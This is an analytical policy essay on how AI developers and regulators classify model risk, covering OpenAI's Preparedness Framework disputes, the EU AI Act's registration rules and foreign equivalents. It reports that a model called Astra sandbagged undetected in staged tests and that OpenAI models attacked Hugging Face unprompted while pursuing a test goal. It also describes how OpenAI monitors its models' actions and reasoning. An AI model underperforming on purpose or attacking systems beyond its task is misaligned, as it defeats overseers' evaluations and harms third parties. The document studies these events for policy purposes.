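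A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework requires staff to use testing methods that overcome this, or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. In staged tests, Astra underperformed without detection when pushed to do so. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but low scores are now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

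After testing, OpenAI staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to the company's announcement of its current framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to release. Company leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

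Google DeepMind and Anthropic use similar structures. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and its September 2025 version extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called "AI Safety Levels". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards in place, and began to rely more on published risk reports. In all three companies, management makes the final decision.

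### "Not frontier" and "experimental"

A company can avoid publishing a rating by deciding that a release doesn't need one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card, its report on a model's tests and safeguards. A spokesperson said there would be no card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The next day, the company introduced its revised framework and promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", so the promise depends on which models OpenAI considers frontier models.

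OpenAI later argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than its o3 model and did not give people new ways to interact with AI. This argument is defensible, because a weaker model adds little risk if the company has already tested a stronger one. Critics answered that GPT-4.1 improved on OpenAI's earlier models, especially at coding, and that system cards were outsiders' main way to learn what testing a company had done. Without test results, outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the model was weaker in the areas that matter for safety.

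Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under a different label, "experimental", in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model for safety and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. But within days of the release, it had opened the model to users of the free version of its app. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing.

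Google's label is harder to defend than OpenAI's because "experimental" describes how finished a product is, while the risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it. A company could reasonably delay the card while a few hundred testers try a model, but not once anyone can open an account and use it.

A card can also leave out one version of a model. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Which models a company documents can matter as much as the levels it gives them.

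### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model High for cybersecurity for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice an attack. But it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards for a High rating.

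The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the web test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. If such a small gap helped to decide the level, a company that wanted the lower rating could easily have argued that it didn't matter.

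The dispute was about which safeguards the rating required. For a model with High cyber ability, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the model's developers did not intend, "for large-scale internal deployment". The entry gives no other condition. In a neighbouring column explaining the risk, OpenAI warns that a model might bypass the company's controls if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

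OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that it needed the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the system card. The company also said, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

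The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating alone triggered the safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

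The critics have the better reading of the safeguards column. OpenAI has some support elsewhere in the framework, where the entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model has High or Critical abilities. The requirement's placement there suggests that autonomy matters. But its only stated condition is a High or Critical rating, which GPT-5.3-Codex also had in biology.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its decision. When it could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, it assumed that the model did. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked this ability. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even on its own reading.

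OpenAI's reading could still be a defensible interpretation rather than a deliberate attempt to avoid the safeguards. OpenAI published its clarification in the same document that announced the model, so outsiders could not tell whether it adopted that reading before or after the test results came in. An internal document from before the tests would help settle this.

### Were the July 2026 models Critical?

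Two OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity because in tests it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The other had not yet been released.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several outside experts argued the models had met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework supported this because the attack lasted a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker). Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

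OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

A model can meet the Critical definition in two ways. The first requires the model to find and build exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. One incident can hardly show that a model has this ability, and Johnston accepted that "all severity levels" is open to dispute. The phrase might, for example, require the model to take control of the core of an operating system, which is harder than breaking into a web service.

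The second way to qualify fits the incident better. The model must plan and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The models were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Whether they qualified depends mostly on whether Hugging Face's systems were "hardened" and the strategy was "novel", and security experts could reasonably disagree about both.

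I think the incident made a confident High rating difficult to defend, although it did not prove that the models were Critical. In February, OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex the higher level because it could not rule that level out. By the same standard, it should have treated the July models as Critical unless it had evidence that they fell short of that level. In a statement on 7 August, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but did not give a level for the unreleased model.

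The incident also weakened OpenAI's position in the February dispute. Models that attack another company for days without direction seem to have long-range autonomy, so even OpenAI's narrower reading would now require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had some safeguards in place. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or use of a model with tools.

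### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

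The main evidence came from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the necessary tools but no ideas about how to reach it. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

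Some of the other evidence was less clear. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. The security company Irregular also tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

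Companies do not always pick the lowest level they could defend. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for a High rating, since both parts of the Critical definition refer to hardened systems, but it chose Critical. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them.

These decisions do not show that OpenAI would be as cautious in every case. It was under heavy scrutiny after July, and a Critical rating signals to customers that a model is exceptionally capable. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical, so the rating itself caused little further delay.

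The framework's instruction to halt development therefore had less effect than its wording suggests. OpenAI never reported stopping all development of Astra. After 7 August, it paused work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements and continued other work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run that it had paused.

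OpenAI can argue that it complied. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had specified them before it made the designation. But the company decides when its assessment is complete, so it can prepare the safeguards first and make the rating official later. A rule that treated "cannot rule out Critical" as Critical would remove most of that freedom. OpenAI followed a rule of this kind for the High level in February.

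### What the rating changed

The higher level still meant extra work for OpenAI, which encrypted saved copies of Astra and isolated the environments where the model could run code. Staff could use a new version internally only after it passed tests of whether it behaved as intended.

OpenAI also began monitoring all internal use of Astra that involves tools. Automated systems check the model's actions and its written reasoning, and alert staff to serious concerns. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

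Some of the delay came from the July incident rather than the rating. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The company would probably have needed many of the new controls even if Astra had stayed at High.

Most people could use Astra within days despite its Critical rating. Outside the company, the rating mostly changed what people could do with the model. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of such attempts to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system could also pause ordinary users' legitimate tasks.

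### GPT-6.2 and the framework's revision

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully. Most of the current framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had written the Critical thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and now had to apply them to its own products.

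OpenAI was still using the old levels in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rates Astra High for self-improvement, the first model OpenAI has released outside the company at that level. This wording does not rule out that a model used only inside OpenAI reached that level earlier.

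OpenAI also accepted a higher level for self-improvement, and Mowshowitz gives the company credit for it. But this added little burden, since a High level for self-improvement requires only strong security controls, which GPT-6.2 Astra already needed because of its cyber abilities.

The September decision to keep GPT-6 Astra below High is more open to question. In one test, the model solved 78% of 41 real problems in OpenAI's research code, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold. Someone comparing the result with the written definition of High, which is the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher, might have expected a High rating. But an engineer does much more than fix bugs, and OpenAI also used four other tests.

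### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI misapplied its safeguards table in February, it may have broken the law.

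The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. These duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a single fine would be less than a day's revenue for any of them. Several violations could add up, though, and a public case would also damage a company's reputation. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

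SB 53 requires a company's framework to include thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets the company set them. Johnston described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less. Suppose one company commits to extra safeguards for any model that solves 70% of a named set of hacking tasks, and another does so for any model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to hacking. If both release a model that solves 75% without the safeguards, the first has clearly broken its promise, while the second can dispute what counts as a bottleneck. In the earlier inequality, vague wording lowers q, the chance that a reviewer overturns the company's classification.

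A company can also set the threshold so high that few models reach it. OpenAI defines "severe harm" in its framework as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that planned only for harm on the scale OpenAI describes could miss many events that the law was meant to cover.

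SB 53 limits this incentive by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Employees and customers may also object if a company visibly weakens its promises. Precise thresholds can protect a company by letting it show that it complied.

It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made frameworks looser. Anthropic gave up its promise about training only weeks after the law took effect, but it cited competition from companies that had made no such promise.

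In its upcoming revision, OpenAI could settle the February dispute by requiring misalignment safeguards for every model with High cyber ability, or it could write its autonomy condition into the safeguards column. The second option would look like a retreat but might change little in practice, because OpenAI's recent models can already work for many hours without direction.

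## Requiring developers to record and publish their reasons

OpenAI published its interpretation of the disputed safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so critics could compare that interpretation with the framework. But a vendor that decides its recruitment software is not high-risk may never have to explain that decision publicly. The AI Act requires some providers to record why they chose a low tier, and in 2026 EU legislators had to decide how much of that reasoning the public would see.

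### What a provider must write and file

A provider that uses the Article 6(3) filter avoids the high-risk duties, and so do its customers, but the provider still has two smaller duties. It must write an assessment before the system reaches the market and give it to a national authority on request (Article 6(4)), and it must register the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)).

The European Commission's draft guidelines say that the assessment should describe:

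- the system's intended purpose
- why the system falls under a use listed in Annex III
- which filter condition applies, and why
- why the system does not profile people

If an authority rejects a provider's use of the filter, a provider that has already explained why Annex III covers its product will struggle to argue that the product was never covered. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise claiming from the start that the product falls outside Annex III, which also avoids both duties.

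The database entry is much shorter than the assessment. It originally had nine fields, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, and the European Union's 2026 amendment removed two.

| Field | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Kept |
| Details of anyone filing for the provider | Kept |
| Details of any authorised representative | Kept |
| Trade name and other identification | Kept |
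| Intended purpose | Kept |
| Filter condition the provider relies on | Kept |
| Short summary of the grounds | Removed |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Kept |
| Member States where the system is available | Removed |

A reader of the entry can now learn that a provider relies on the "preparatory task" condition, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies. An official in Portugal also cannot tell from the entry whether the product is on sale there.

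Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can get it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. Rejected applicants and competitors have no right to it. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the whole entry goes into a non-public section of the database.

The register will probably start almost empty. Legislators did not postpone Article 49, but its duty to register exempted systems depends on the filter, which does not apply until December 2027. Developers must also complete the assessment and registration before a product reaches the market, so products already on sale when the filter takes effect may never appear in the register.

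### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration while keeping the written assessment. It argued that exempted systems pose no significant risk, so the administrative burden was not justified.

The Commission estimated the saving by starting with about 222,750 EU companies that use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop AI, that 10% of those developers have high-risk systems, and that a fifth of those could use the filter. That left 1,485 companies. Each would save 2.5 hours of work at €40 an hour, or €100, for a total of €148,500 a year. The Commission expected its targeted changes to the Act to save at least €297 million a year, so this change contributed about 0.05% of that amount.

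The estimate may be too low because it leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees and counts only one system per company. But even ten times as many entries would cost only about €1.5 million.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to abolish the register. A better reason is that the register may add little, since the provider has to write the assessment anyway and an authority can ask for it. A small vendor might also lose customers who see its harmless product in a database known for high-risk systems.

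The Commission's argument about risk is circular, though. It treats exempted systems as low-risk, which assumes that their providers classified them correctly, but the register exists partly to help others find misclassified systems. An authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to deleting the registration requirement in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026). They warned that deletion would give providers "an undesirable incentive" to claim the exemption without critical analysis. They also argued that registration lets buyers check a product before using it and alerts authorities before it reaches the market. The public could read a provider's grounds for claiming the exemption, so a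 provider with poor grounds would risk its reputation.

Registration also lets an authority compare vendors. If two sell nearly identical software and only one registers it as high-risk, the authority can ask the other to explain the difference.

According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council both restored the duty to register, and the deal they reached with the Commission in May kept it but simplified its content. In its final text, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

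The compromise kept the alert to authorities but gave up much of the public accountability, for which the EDPB and EDPS had relied on the public being able to read the grounds. The saving was trivial. If a provider needed half an hour to summarise an assessment it had already written, removing the summary would save €20 per entry, or about €30,000 a year across the Commission's 1,485 companies.

### A weak explanation and a strong one

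Suppose a company sells ClaimSort, an invented product that sorts the documents people submit with housing benefit claims. Annex III covers systems that evaluate eligibility for such benefits, and the company relies on the filter. The table shows two ways the company could explain that decision.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Helps caseworkers process claims efficiently | Sorts documents into nine fixed folders and lists any that are missing |
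| Which condition applies? | Preparatory task | Narrow procedural task |
| Who acts on the output? | A human stays in control | A caseworker confirms that a document is missing before the office contacts the claimant or pauses the claim |
| How often do people overrule it? | No answer | In a trial, caseworkers moved 30 of 1,000 documents, and a later check found ten more in the wrong folder |
| Which uses does it block? | Customers must follow the law | Customers cannot add folders, scores or comments about claimants |
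| What would change the tier? | No answer | Ranking claims, recommending decisions, or pausing a claim without confirmation |

The weak answers would fit many products, including one that recommends which claims to refuse. Nobody could prove them wrong without inspecting the software.

Several people could test the strong answers. A claimant who applies at 3 a.m. and gets a letter about a missing payslip a minute later has good evidence that no caseworker confirmed it. A council employee can try to add a folder called "suspicious". If the company promises in its next brochure to put urgent claims first, a competitor can point out that the company had said ranking would change the tier.

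An overrule rate needs a separate count of errors. In the trial, caseworkers changed only 3% of the results, which could mean that the software was good or that they were not paying attention. The later check found that the software made 40 mistakes and caseworkers caught 30 of them. The remaining ten could still delay someone's benefit, but an official can now judge how serious that is.

Only the answers to the first two questions belong in the EU database. The European Commission's draft does not specifically ask for overrule rates, blocked uses or events that would change the tier, even in the private assessment. The Commission could add them to the final version without changing the law. It already encourages deployers to check the database when they buy an exempted system, and a careful council could ask for the other four answers before signing a contract.

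The company has to write its assessment before launch, so its first overrule rate can only come from a trial. Caseworkers may become less careful after a year of using the product. The Act requires the provider to keep its database entry up to date, but the draft does not specify when the provider should revise the assessment behind that entry.

### Making providers declare that a rule does not cover them

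Registration under the filter is a negative declaration, a public statement that the heavier duties do not apply. Such a declaration helps with null compliance, the problem in New York, where an employer's silence could mean either that it had broken the law or that the law did not cover its tool.

Suppose New York had required every employer with more than 100 staff to file a one-line statement about its use of hiring software. An employer could write "We use none" or "We use a score, but give the interview more weight". An employer that filed nothing would be in breach, whatever software it used. The city could pick 50 statements at random and ask those employers to show how their recruiters made decisions. The statements could still be false, but inspectors would have specific claims to check.

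The AI Act requires a declaration for only one of the ways out of the high-risk tier.

| What the provider concludes | Written assessment | Database entry |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III lists the use, but the filter applies | Yes | Yes |
| Annex III does not list the use | No | No |
| The product is not an AI system | No | No |
| The AI in a regulated product is not a safety component | No | No |

A provider can therefore avoid leaving a record by choosing a different argument. For example, ClaimSort's vendor could say its product manages documents and has nothing to do with eligibility. That claim might be weaker than its claim under the filter, but an authority would be less likely to see it.

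The same gap affects products whose classification is fairly clear. New Article 6(1b), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes an AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its only function is to optimise performance. This appears to cover the AI in the household boiler, since its failure could cause the boiler to produce carbon monoxide. But a manufacturer that wrongly decided otherwise would not have to register its decision.

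The EU could close much of this gap by requiring every provider that markets AI in the eight Annex III areas to file a short declaration. If all 74,250 AI developers in the Commission's estimate filed one entry a year at €100 each, the cost would be about €7.4 million a year. Many of them work in other areas, so the cost could be lower. Extending the requirement to every AI product would be hard to justify, because makers of spelling checkers would have to file too.

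A declaration requirement also needs a penalty for providers who don't file. The AI Office can fine providers of the systems it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which would include failing to register. For other systems, the Act's main list of fines does not mention Article 49(2), so the penalty will depend on national rules. A weak national penalty would give providers less reason to register.

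### Canada's published assessments

Canada requires fuller explanations from its own government. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels. Departments must publish the results even for the lowest level, so a low classification comes with reasons that outsiders can read.

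The score still depends on the department's own answers. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the questionnaire takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system that scored 55% then falls from Level III to Level II and faces lighter requirements. A department could get this result by overstating its safeguards, but anyone who reads the published answers can see that the deduction changed the level and can question the safeguards the department claimed.

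The published assessments cover only part of the government's AI. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools across the federal government, which had published fewer than 30 assessments. Departments may still have followed the rule, because the directive excludes some older systems, as well as tools that do not support administrative decisions. But departments do not have to publish their reasons for excluding a tool, so outsiders again cannot tell whether a missing assessment reflects an exclusion or a breach.

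### What to publish about a model's capability level

The explanation for a capability rating has to cover tests as well as uses. A useful one would contain:

- the threshold's wording and the company's interpretation of it, dated before testing
- the version of the model tested, its tools, and whether its safeguards were on
- each result beside the threshold set in advance, with the scoring rules
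- the best evidence for a higher level, and why the company rejected it
- who made the decision, and whether any reviewer disagreed
- what would change the rating, and when the company will test again

An interpretation recorded with its date would have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Scoring rules also matter. GPT-6 Astra passed one biology test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

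Companies should also explain why they consider a model too weak to need a full report. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have published a page comparing the model with o3 on tests of dangerous abilities. Critics could then have examined the comparison instead of arguing about the label.

Some details would help attackers, such as a working exploit or the exact questions in a biological weapons test. A company can withhold these and still publish the number of tasks, the scores and the thresholds.

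### Why published reasons may not help

A provider can choose the tier it wants and then ask a lawyer to write the reasons. The reasons may still be correct, but they did not produce the decision. This is harder to do if the reasons are dated before the test results or the marketing plan. It is also harder if the provider has to state what would change the tier, because it can be held to that statement later.

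A provider can copy a standard reason from a template, such as "the system performs a preparatory task and does not replace human judgement", and use a language model to make it sound specific to the product. Regulators can respond by asking for claims that could be proved false, such as the number of folders or the result of a trial.

Providers may object that these facts are trade secrets. The objection is reasonable for source code, training data and some prompts, which an authority can read in confidence. It is much weaker for a list of blocked uses or a statement of who confirms a result, since customers can usually see both. Publishing an overrule rate might embarrass a company, but it would do little to help competitors copy the product.

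A public register also deters developers only if somebody reads it, because otherwise publication doesn't raise p, the chance of review in the earlier inequality. The small number of entries helps here. An official who spent one hour on each of the Commission's 1,485 companies would finish in less than a working year. Reading 74,250 declarations at the same speed would occupy more than 40 officials for a year, so authorities would have to check a sample.

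No one yet knows whether EU registration changes how providers classify their systems, because the duty is not yet in operation. The warning from the EDPB and EDPS about incentives was a prediction. New York's withheld audits suggest that disclosure can encourage low classifications if only covered companies have to publish. Requiring companies to give reasons for a low classification as well would weaken that incentive.

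The Commission could test the effect when registration begins. It could invite a random half of the providers using the filter to publish a summary of their grounds, and have reviewers classify a sample from both halves. If the invited providers withdrew more claims than the others, or had fewer rejected by the reviewers, that would be a good reason to restore the deleted field.

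## Classification by someone other than the developer

Publishing a provider's reasons achieves little unless someone with the power to reject them reads them. Lawmakers can arrange this in four ways.

| Design | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling before release | A regulator | Before launch | The developer's description and documents | The developer, through a fee, or the taxpayer |
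| Third-party assessment | A private assessor | Usually before launch | Documents and tests | Usually the developer |
| Review after release | A regulator | Once it has grounds for suspicion | The product, its marketing and how customers use it | The taxpayer, unless the regulator can recover its costs |
| Random audit | A regulator, or an assessor it appoints | Any time after launch | The same, for products drawn by lot | The taxpayer, or a levy on the industry |

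The EU relies on review after release to catch AI systems that have been placed in too low a tier. Yew and colleagues cite several legal scholars, including Sandra Wachter, who criticise the Article 6(3) filter because providers apply it to their own systems. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, replies that this is a deliberate choice rather than a loophole, and that it was made partly to avoid sending every classification to a third party.

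### Asking the regulator first

Makers of medical devices can ask for an official view of their product's class before they sell it. In the United States, section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a company send the FDA a description of the product, its intended use and any draft labelling. The FDA has 60 days to reply. It charged about $7,800 per request in the 2026 fiscal year, and half that for small businesses. Its reply is an opinion based on what the company wrote, and doesn't give permission to sell the device.

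A ruling issued before release covers only the product the company describes. If the AI Act had a procedure for such rulings, a vendor could describe its document assistant as a tool for invoices, receive a reassuring letter, and then demonstrate the assistant to recruiters. The letter would not cover recruitment, but somebody would still have to notice that use. A ruling before release works well for settling what a rule means for a given set of facts, but whoever issues it can't check facts that don't exist yet, such as who buys the product.

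Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer classifies its own device, and for anything above the lowest class a notified body (a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products) reviews the file. If the two disagree about the class, Article 51 refers the dispute to the authority in the manufacturer's country. This takes little of the authority's time because it handles only contested cases.

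A manufacturer that wrongly puts its medical device in the lowest class usually has no notified body checking that classification. The same would happen under the AI Act, where a vendor of recruitment software doesn't need a notified body even if it classifies the software as high-risk.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has the closest thing to a 513(g) request for AI. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, and puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column by a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, explains the procedure. A company must first review whether its product will be used in a listed area, such as hiring, lending or health care, and then how serious the effects could be, including how much people actually intervene. If it still has doubts, it can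 ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The request must include an outline of the product and its training data.

When the ministry drafted the detailed rules, it promised a result within 30 days, Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry can extend that period. A free support desk gives advice but does not rule on whether a system is high-impact.

By September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, 117 of them about high-impact status, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. These were requests for advice, and the ministry does not appear to have published how many companies asked for a formal confirmation or what it told them.

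Companies also have reasons to wait. The government has suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, although the duties still apply. It is also rewriting the criteria. 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that officials aim to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that the meaning of the key phrase "significant impact" depends on one's point of view, and that binding law should define it.

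The procedure helps a company that has made an honest mistake or is unsure how to read the law. It does little about a company that wants the lower tier, because that company won't use it. A bill described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) would let the state designate high-risk models itself, but only where they could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

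Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, requires providers to classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a classification dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before anyone uses the system. A provider that can't decide on a tier may ask the ministry for guidance based on its technical file. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. Many dossiers are therefore not due yet, and it is too early to judge how well the ministry checks them.

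A provider that chooses the low tier doesn't have to file a dossier, so the ministry has the least information about the products it would most want to check. The medium tier helps a little, because a provider that wants to avoid only the high-risk duties still has to file something. It would have to understate the risk by two tiers to avoid filing altogether.

### How Article 80 works

Article 80 of the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, lets a national market surveillance authority overturn a provider's use of the filter after the system is on the market. The Act gives providers no right to a ruling.

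1. The authority needs "sufficient reason to consider" that the system is high-risk. Anyone can supply that reason, since Article 85 lets any person or company complain. The authority can also use the EU database to decide what to check.
2. It evaluates the system against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines don't bind courts, but this step gives them real weight.
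3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a date it sets. It also tells the Commission and other countries if customers there use the system.
4. If the provider misses the date, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market. A provider that meant to circumvent the requirements faces a fine even if it complies in time.

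The Act sets no maximum period for the third step, whereas an authority that finds a breach in a system presenting a risk under Article 79 must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correcting it. A provider with a weak claim to the filter could therefore keep selling for months while it writes the documents it should have had at launch. Authorities could prevent some of this delay by setting short deadlines for products that affect many people.

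Article 80 also covers only providers that relied on the filter. If a vendor claims that its product falls outside Annex III, the authority has to use its general powers over products or Article 79, which applies based on the danger a system poses rather than its tier. The vendor might also dispute access. The Act gives authorities full access to training data, and as a last resort to source code, for "high-risk AI systems", and the authority has not yet established that the system is one. This objection probably fails, because general EU product law lets authorities demand documents and inspect products before they have proved a breach.

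If a national authority suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office can order the company to explain its system, appoint outside experts, and recover its full costs from a company that broke the rules. It can also accept binding commitments and close the case. This may fix the product quickly, but it could leave other vendors without a clear decision on the tier.

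### How many authorities are ready?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both the market surveillance and notifying authorities the Act requires, 12, including Germany and France, had done so only partly, and six had designated none, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute (2026). Article 80 requires only a market surveillance authority, so Spain, which had one but had not finished designating its notifying authorities, can be counted with the nine.

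Other counts differ widely. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 countries, while the law firm CMS gives a far higher figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Sources also conflict about Denmark. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had still not named a supervisor, but the Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law that named three a year earlier.

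None of these figures measures how many officials could judge whether a recruitment tool materially influences a decision. Countries have until December 2027, when the filter starts to apply, to hire and train them, and an authority that is set up in law but not staffed won't make review more likely.

### When the developer pays the assessor

A private assessor can be faster than a regulator and may know more about the technology. But an assessor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please the developer.

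*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half the plants kept this arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

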